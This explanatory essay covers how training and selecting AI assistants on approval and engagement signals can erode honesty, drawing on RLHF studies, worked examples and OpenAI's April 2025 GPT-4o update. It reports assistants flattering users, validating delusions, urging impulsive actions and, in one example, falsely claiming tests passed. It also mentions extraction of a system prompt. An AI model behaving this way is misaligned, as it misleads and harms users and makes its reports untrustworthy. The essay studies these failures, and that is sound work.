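# Redesigning reward signals so that AI assistants stay honest when engagement pays

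## What a deployed assistant is rewarded for

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that a company has trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. In much of this further training, the model writes responses, a person, program or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called a reward signal, and whoever or whatever assigns it is called the grader.

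Once an assistant is released, its users also score it, mostly without realizing it. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, keep chatting or stop, and return the next day or don't. These signals are cheap to collect and come from the people the product is for, but they measure how users reacted to an answer, not whether it was true or helped them. A company that trains or selects its models on such signals may end up with an assistant that pleases people at the expense of honesty. Researchers and companies have proposed several changes to the reward signals that might prevent this, and judging those proposals requires knowing where user signals enter training and model selection.

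### From raw model to release

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people, or a program standing in for them, rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the basic three-step recipe for assistants, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

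Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to produce similar ones. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

The second step produces a reward model, a separate model that predicts which responses people would prefer. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine candidate responses from best to worst. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and training fits these numbers to the rankings by the rule

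P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that a contractor would choose A about 73% of the time. Contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had not trained on 69.6% of the time, so they came fairly close to what human disagreement allows. Still, a reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and here there are two substitutions. The score stands in for a contractor's preference, and the contractor's preference stands in for the wishes of whoever typed the prompt, a stranger whose intentions the contractor had to guess.

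The third step, reinforcement learning, no longer uses human graders. The model repeatedly writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This technique is powerful. Contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

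ChatGPT's updates in 2025 still used this basic method, with more reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning on rewards from a variety of sources. The considerations behind these rewards include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI writes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's final behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the inputs used to teach its models.

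A developer who wants to use clicks as a reward must first train a model to predict them, because no user has seen the responses being scored. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team assembled a million examples, oversampled messages with the reaction until they made up a tenth of the set, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a response would receive it. They used that probability as a reward signal alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

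After training a candidate model, the company reviews it. In 2025, OpenAI's review consisted of automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests, and finally an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Safety tests could block a launch. OpenAI had used tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) mostly to track progress, but it promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking future launches.

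### Selection shapes behaviour too

Suppose a company keeps every user signal out of training. It trains five candidate models, which differ a little in warmth and bluntness because their data and settings differ. It runs A/B tests and releases the candidate whose users come back most often. If slightly more flattery makes people slightly more likely to return, the more flattering candidates will win more often than chance, and the next round of development starts from a winner. After enough rounds, the product has moved towards flattery, although no training reward contained usage data.

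*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model during training, to the development of a single organism. In the same analogy, developers, consumers and regulators act like natural selection when they choose which models to use, copy or ban.

*SAGE* (2026) describes a fairly pure case of selection on a usage metric. A team ran eight cycles of improvement on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, changing only the prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. In each cycle, an automated procedure wrote new prompts based on recent conversations, the team tested them against the current one for about 48 hours, and the best performer became the new default. The target was day-one retention, the share of users who return the day after. Multiplying the measured gains of the eight cycles gives a rise of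 29.4%, but this is an overestimate because the winner of a noisy test is usually partly lucky. After a statistical correction for that luck, the rise was 13.2%, and the 95% band lay above zero from the fifth cycle onward. So selection on a usage metric can move that metric a good deal without any training reward. We can't tell from retention whether Ash became less honest, since people might return to a mental-health chatbot because it helps them or because it has become more agreeable.

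Engagement also affects which training methods developers choose. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta's social-chat team switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it gave better engagement in A/B tests. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the average rate of Love reactions forecast by a predictor and the rate users later gave. They suggest also using the predictor, alongside checks on factuality and safety, to stop releases that would lower the rate. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update of GPT-4o based on good A/B results and withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

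A remedy that only cleans up the training reward therefore leaves a second channel open.

### Approval, benefit and honesty

Discussions of this subject are easily confused because words like "satisfaction" cover several things. Approval is how much a user likes a response when it arrives. Engagement is how much and how often people use the product, whether or not they gain from it. User benefit is how much better off a person is, by their own considered standards, after the consequences have occurred. A click is evidence of approval, and server logs record engagement directly. Ordinary chat logs contain no comparable evidence of benefit, which may take months to appear.

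An assistant is honest when it says what its own information supports, including how sure it is, without creating false impressions. That information is what the model absorbed in training and what it has in front of it in the conversation. Honesty is different from being right, and harder to measure. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that testing it would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, and that nobody could read beliefs off a black box. They instead measured truthfulness, or whether the model's statements about the world are true.

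Deception is creating a false belief in the user that the model's own information contradicts. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation beyond what the evidence supports. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in a 2026 study of people seeking personal guidance, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly whatever the person wanted to hear. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

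Deception and sycophancy overlap, but they are not the same. A coding assistant that reports a successful test run when it ran no tests is deceptive but not sycophantic.

Some invented cases show how far apart these quantities can come.

A novelist asks whether a manuscript is ready to send out, and the assistant replies that the first hundred pages need heavy cutting. The answer is honest if the model's reading of the text supports it. Approval will probably be low, but the novelist could benefit considerably, provided they don't take the question to a more encouraging chatbot instead.

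Another user asks for a tax deadline. The rule changed after the model's training data ended, nothing in that data hinted at a change, and the assistant gives the old date. The user clicks thumbs-up and then files late. The answer was false, well received and harmful, but not deceptive, so a penalty on deception would not have prevented it. Better information or a warning that the deadline might have changed would have helped.

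A third user pastes in a budget for a café and asks for an opinion. The reply fairly praises the location and the menu but doesn't mention that the budgeted rent is higher than the projected revenue. The user comes away believing the plan is sound, though the budget shows otherwise, so the reply is both sycophantic and deceptive by omission. A grader who checked it sentence by sentence would still pass it, because every sentence is true.

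A person asks an assistant why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. The assistant points out a missing bracket, and the person adds it and closes the window. The reply was honest and very helpful, but a metric that counts continued conversation as success would rank it below one that only partly solved the problem and asked a friendly follow-up question.

### The combined reward

When a developer uses several reward signals, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. For a prompt x and a response y, write r₁, r₂ and so on for the individual scores and w₁, w₂ for their weights. Training then maximises the average of

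w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … − β [log π(y given x) − log π₀(y given x)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The bracket is positive when the response has become more likely since the start of training, so the last term penalizes drift from the starting model. Averaged over the model's own responses, the bracket equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. Developers add the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on, and a model that drifts far enough will produce bad responses that score well.

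Meta's experiment with Love reactions gives an example of real weights. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted Love. Each of the three objectives had its own set of prompts. In a live A/B test, the weight of 0.1 raised Love reactions by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 raised them by 28%, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

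In a made-up example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and thumbs-up has a weight of w, the honest answer totals 0.8 + 0.4w and the flattering one totals 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering answer therefore scores higher overall when w exceeds 0.4.

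The trained model's behavior also depends on β. In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert derives the best possible solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(R/β), where R is the response's total reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the two answers are the only ones possible, the starting model flatters 10% of the time, and β is 0.05, a value Lambert cites from a current open training codebase.

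| Weight on thumbs-up | Total, honest answer | Total, flattering answer | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 98% |

At a weight of 0.4, the two rewards are equal and training doesn't change how often the model flatters. Training reduces flattery below that weight and increases it above. As the weight rises from 0.4 to 1, the model goes from flattering one time in ten to nearly always. With β ten times larger, it would flatter only 17% of the time at a weight of 1. The drift penalty limits the change, but it doesn't favor honesty, and it will also keep a model that already flatters close to that habit.

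The threshold of 0.4 belongs to these particular scores. Had the thumbs-up predictor reported on a scale from 0 to 10, the same switch would have come at 0.04, so a published weight reveals little unless one also knows the scale of the scores, and Meta's 0.3 cannot be set against the 0.4 here. The threshold also varies from prompt to prompt. Where honesty and approval go together, as with a correct and welcome answer to a factual question, no weight on thumbs-up does any harm. The damage falls on the prompts where they conflict, which may be few enough to vanish in an average. (Developers can instead put hard limits on some signals, so that no amount of approval makes up for a failure of honesty.)

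Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for models that operate software tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave out the drift penalty. Part of the reason is that a program can check results such as whether code works, and rewards based on such checks are much harder to exploit than a reward model's guess. This reasoning doesn't apply to predicted approval, which is a reward model's guess.

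### Three premises

The case for expecting user signals to erode honesty rests on three premises.

The first claim is that raters favour pleasing answers over honest ones when the two conflict, which isn't obviously true of all raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that after training on contractors' rankings, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have stayed within a supplied text. But those contractors had passed a screening test and had written instructions to take truthfulness into account, while users who tap a heart have had neither screening nor instructions.

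The next premise is that optimisation amplifies the preference, so even a slight bias among raters can matter. If raters choose the pleasing answer over the honest one 55% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the pleasing answer 0.2 points higher. Under Lambert's formula with β at 0.05, that gap would lead a model that began by giving each answer half the time to give the pleasing one 98% of the time. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution and mixes in other signals, so how much amplification occurs in practice is an empirical question.

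The third premise is that honesty reduces usage, and companies earn from usage. If so, developers lose money, at least in the short run, by fixing what would otherwise be an engineering fault they had every reason to fix. Han and colleagues found weak evidence for the premise. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a first-day share of Love reactions ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjustment for how heavily each person used the product that first day. But people who like a product will both react with Love and come back, whatever the chatbot tells them, and the researchers did not vary how honest the answers were.

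## Why people's ratings are a poor guide to honesty

People can rate a dishonest answer highly because they don't notice what is wrong with it, or because they notice and like it anyway. More time or a search engine might help a rater catch an error, but neither helps much if the rater prefers the wrong answer. The evidence that people rate pleasing answers above honest ones is mixed for paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions, and stronger for users judging answers about their own lives.

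### Paid raters

In an early test at Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that five assistants of the time deferred to users (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). Claude 1.3, for instance, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer. The researchers then examined whether people's ratings helped cause this behaviour.

Researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to what the user believed. A regression then estimated how much each feature counted in the crowdworkers' choices. It fitted the same curve as a reward model does, but used a weighted sum of the 23 features instead of a single learned score.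 The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances, so crowdworkers rewarded both truth and agreement. A six-point effect is hard to notice in a single comparison, but it is about as large as the preference for pleasing answers in the earlier worked example, where raters chose them 55% of the time, five points above an even split, and ideal optimisation made them nearly certain.

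To see what raters do when truth and agreement conflict, the team assembled 266 misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, and crowdworkers chose between a reply that explained why it was wrong and one that agreed persuasively. Each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those to which Claude 2 assigned a higher probability of being true. None of the raters was the user who had stated the misconception, so they had no pride at stake, and their errors look like failures to notice that the agreeing reply was wrong.

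The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored replies that agreed with a misconception above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

Collecting more ratings doesn't necessarily make them a better guide to honesty, because it averages out random errors but not a bias that most raters share. Suppose each rater independently picks the honest answer 60% of the time. A majority of five will then pick it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each rater picks it only 45% of the time, a majority of five will pick it 41% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 16%.

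Later work suggests that the lean depends on the question and on who is rating. *ELEPHANT* (2025) covers 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other preference datasets. The responses that people preferred contained more indirect language and more emotional validation, which need not be dishonest, but they accepted the user's framing of the problem no more often than the rejected responses.

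*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Meta, re-examines HH-RLHF and two other datasets to check whether the agreement users received was warranted. An automatic grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

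| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims (points) | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

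Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and the gap was often widest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems fair for the three datasets together, but Chatbot Arena most resembles a deployed product, since its voters are members of the public comparing replies to their own prompts. In that dataset, the gap was 23.4 points when the user was wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter, and only 14.2 points when the user was right about a fact. It also widened from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes rose, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. However, Chatbot Arena voters usually compare two different models, so they may sometimes have preferred the agreeable reply for other reasons.

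Such ratings do not necessarily make models sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that three openly documented models were, on average, about as sycophantic before preference training as after it.

### Users judging answers about themselves

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied advice about the user's own conduct. It first compared 11 models with people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' average was 48% higher (49% in the abstract). These are apparently percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model's bar with the difference from 39%. That would put the models' average at about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would put it at 58%.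 The endorsement rate also excludes replies that took no explicit side, and the typical model took a side on only 885 of 3,027 requests.

The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' behaviour 51% of the time. On statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the rate was 47%.

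The endorsements rarely sounded like flattery. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend by pretending to be unemployed for two years. The model replied that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The endorsing model took the user's side about as often as leading commercial systems do.

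After the live chats, people who had received endorsement felt about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had received disapproval. They were also half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where endorsement raised people's sense of being right by 43% and 62% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

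Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. These percentages compare average scores, and the 13% amounts to between 0.6 and 0.8 of a point on the seven-point scale. The team measured whether participants intended to return, not whether they did, and actual visits are what matter commercially.

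Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many didn't notice the slant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. People who sincerely want honesty may still give flattery a thumbs-up because they mistake it for honesty.

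The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. The difference in ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of disapproval as much as their liking for approval. No outsider judged who was right in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have deserved the endorsement they got.

The comparison with human answers can also be questioned. Responding to Shaoshuai Meng's letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Cheng and colleagues granted in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect. People treat the same system as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. That weakens any claim about exactly how much more models agree than they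 should. It doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two replies with each other.

### How much agreement people want

If users preferred approval to disapproval without limit, ratings would favour ever more flattery. Experiments that vary the dose suggest otherwise.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even if that meant being less accurate. The fourth had no added instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version with no added instructions 59.6%, and the version instructed to agree 8.7%.

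On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the one without instructions by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the one without instructions on any of the three measures. People engaged about equally with all four versions, averaging three or four exchanges per discussion.

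These participants were discussing opinions, so they did not knowingly prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so a blunt manner might explain the low ratings. Cheng and colleagues separated tone from agreement and found that a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how highly people rated a reply or how inclined they were to return. This suggests that people were responding to agreement itself, at least when discussing their own behaviour.

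*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that extra flattery lowered a chatbot's ratings. Its 1,500 participants made economic choices, such as how to invest or how much to give a stranger, and some consulted a chatbot first. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The two economists suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users like.

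The results differ when people choose an assistant to talk to. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is the clearest sign that people sometimes like a pleasing answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

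These experiments used different tasks and models, so any pattern across them is tentative. Approval seems to rise as an assistant challenges people less, then level off. In practical tasks, it seems to fall once the flattery becomes excessive. If so, training on user ratings wouldn't make assistants flatter people without limit, but a developer who made an assistant franker than today's models would see its ratings drop.

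### Thumbs-up clicks on Claude

Experimental ratings come from people paid to take part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead used ratings that people clicked while using Claude.ai for their own purposes. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what happened afterwards.

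A small Claude model screened 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and filtered out those with nothing relevant, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

The table combines the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary with users' reactions, which come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The reactions cover moderate as well as severe cases.

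| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Severe rate | Share of thumbs-up | Share of thumbs-up where the text showed that distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
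| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but mild cases of each kind were more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk in at least one respect, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting beliefs, and outright invention was rare. In one group of conversations, users said they were under surveillance by relatives, colleagues or intelligence services, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

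Some users reported back after acting on what they had read. Those who had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". Those who had come to believe a conspiracy theory were more likely to write "you've opened my eyes". Most of them showed no regret, although some had lost money or ended relationships.

The striking contrast in ratings between these groups is partly built into the method. The team recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected in those conversations. It also counted thanks and agreement among the signs of an adopted false belief, so high ratings are unsurprising there. The pattern still makes sense, because someone whose message was badly received knows that the advice was poor, while someone who has accepted a false theory thinks that the assistant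 was right.

Only the category of distorted beliefs bears directly on honesty. A frank answer to "am I wrong?" can count as taking over a user's value judgement, and writing a difficult message for someone can count as taking over an action. Users may rate such conversations well simply because they got what they asked for. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, the users who give ratings may not be typical, and none of them saw an alternative reply. The data therefore can't show whether the same users would have rated a more careful answer lower, but they do make it unlikely that users generally notice and dislike this kind of response.

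The team also tested whether a reward model would discourage disempowering responses where users did not. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited such a response, and the team kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 responses to each. The team used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and selects the one the reward model scores highest. If a reward model gives disempowering responses low scores, they should become rarer among the selected responses as N grows.

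With a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the share of such replies barely changed. Training for honesty didn't make the model prevent them, but the model also didn't show the strong preference for them that the thumbs-up data alone would suggest. The test is limited because its prompts were chosen to provoke trouble, and its automatic grader sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

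### Information and harm

Ratings do carry information about honesty, mainly when the rater can see the error. Crowdworkers usually preferred a well-explained correction to a persuasive falsehood, and people making economic choices marked down a chatbot that flattered too much. Ratings are least reliable when the answer concerns the user's own conduct, relationships or cherished beliefs, and when the rater stands to lose something from the truth. The case against ratings is much weaker for factual questions and instructed raters.

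A high rating for a sycophantic answer doesn't show that the answer did harm, either. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded which way each participant in their experiment leaned before anyone consulted the chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's side than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar people who had no chatbot, and accuracy improved in the tasks that had a right answer. This is probably because even slanted advice contained facts and counterarguments that participants hadn't considered. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected AI advice to drive people further apart.

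This is compatible with the damage that Cheng and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with none. A developer choosing a reward signal is deciding between a more flattering assistant and a franker one. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment offers only indirect evidence on that choice, because it showed that extra sycophancy weakened the convergence but did not test a model franker than the ordinary one.

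## What happens when approval or engagement becomes the target

Training can amplify a mild preference for pleasing answers enough to cause harm. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter people far more than the company had intended.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that together the changes seemed to have weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the clicks had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

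A new signal can weaken the others even if nobody lowers their weights. In the earlier business-plan example, putting more weight on thumbs-up was enough to make flattery score highest. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't give the weights or describe the primary signal, so outsiders can't tell how close the company was to such a threshold.

Automated tests of the behaviour of OpenAI's updated model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, so they had no figure to set against the good results. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

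The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions) late on Sunday and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

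Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously, for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation in *The New York Times*. According to four unnamed employees, the company had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful, and one known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. Return rates had become an important measure by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that the company had begun tracking usage in early 2023 and that this "was controversial at the time".

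The same investigation describes a clearer warning than OpenAI's post-mortem does. An unnamed member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three unnamed employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

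OpenAI rolled back HH to GG, a version from late March, partly to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so these cases are better evidence about the versions around it than about HH itself.

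Training on users' preferences seems to have started well before April. *The Wall Street Journal*, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that GPT-4o was trained on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Unnamed people involved in the training said the company called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals scored little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, and engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If that is right, the rollback removed one user signal and left another in place, which would help explain why GG was sycophantic too.

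It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the click reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI's post-mortem reports no test of a version that differed only in the click reward. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, including the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The closest thing to a test of the reward alone is Meta's experiment with Love reactions, in which raising the weight on a predicted user signal lowered the helpfulness score.

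The favourable A/B result is also hard to interpret. Extra flattery lowered a chatbot's ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about HH immediately. People in the A/B test may have liked HH's memory or more recent knowledge enough to put up with its flattery. If so, a single overall preference score would not have shown that the flattery made HH worse.

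### How a small bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons produce a biased reward model, which then produces a more sycophantic assistant. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of the drift depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's view and earning reward. The assistant drifts towards sycophancy if, among the responses it would have given before this training, those that endorse the user's view tend to earn more reward.

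Under Lambert's e^(R/β) formula for the ideal solution, the relation is short. Let A equal 1 for a response that endorses the user's view and 0 for any other. Then

change in the share of endorsing responses = Cov(A, e^(R/β)) / average of e^(R/β),

where the covariance and the average run over the starting model's responses. If β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, the change is roughly

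p(1 − p) × (average reward of endorsing responses − average reward of the rest) / β,

where p is the share of endorsing responses at the start.

Light training follows average scores, so the model will endorse less if endorsing responses score lower on average. Heavy training can make it endorse more even then, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the very highest scores.

Suppose that a model endorses a user's mistaken view 10% of the time. Nine in ten of these endorsements are clumsy, and the reward model scores them at 0.3. The rest are charming and persuasive and score 0.9. Every honest correction scores 0.5. Endorsements average 0.36, so honesty seems to earn more reward. With β at 1, training lowers the share of endorsements from 10% to 9%. With β at 0.05, training raises it to 97%, and nearly all of those endorsements are the charming kind.

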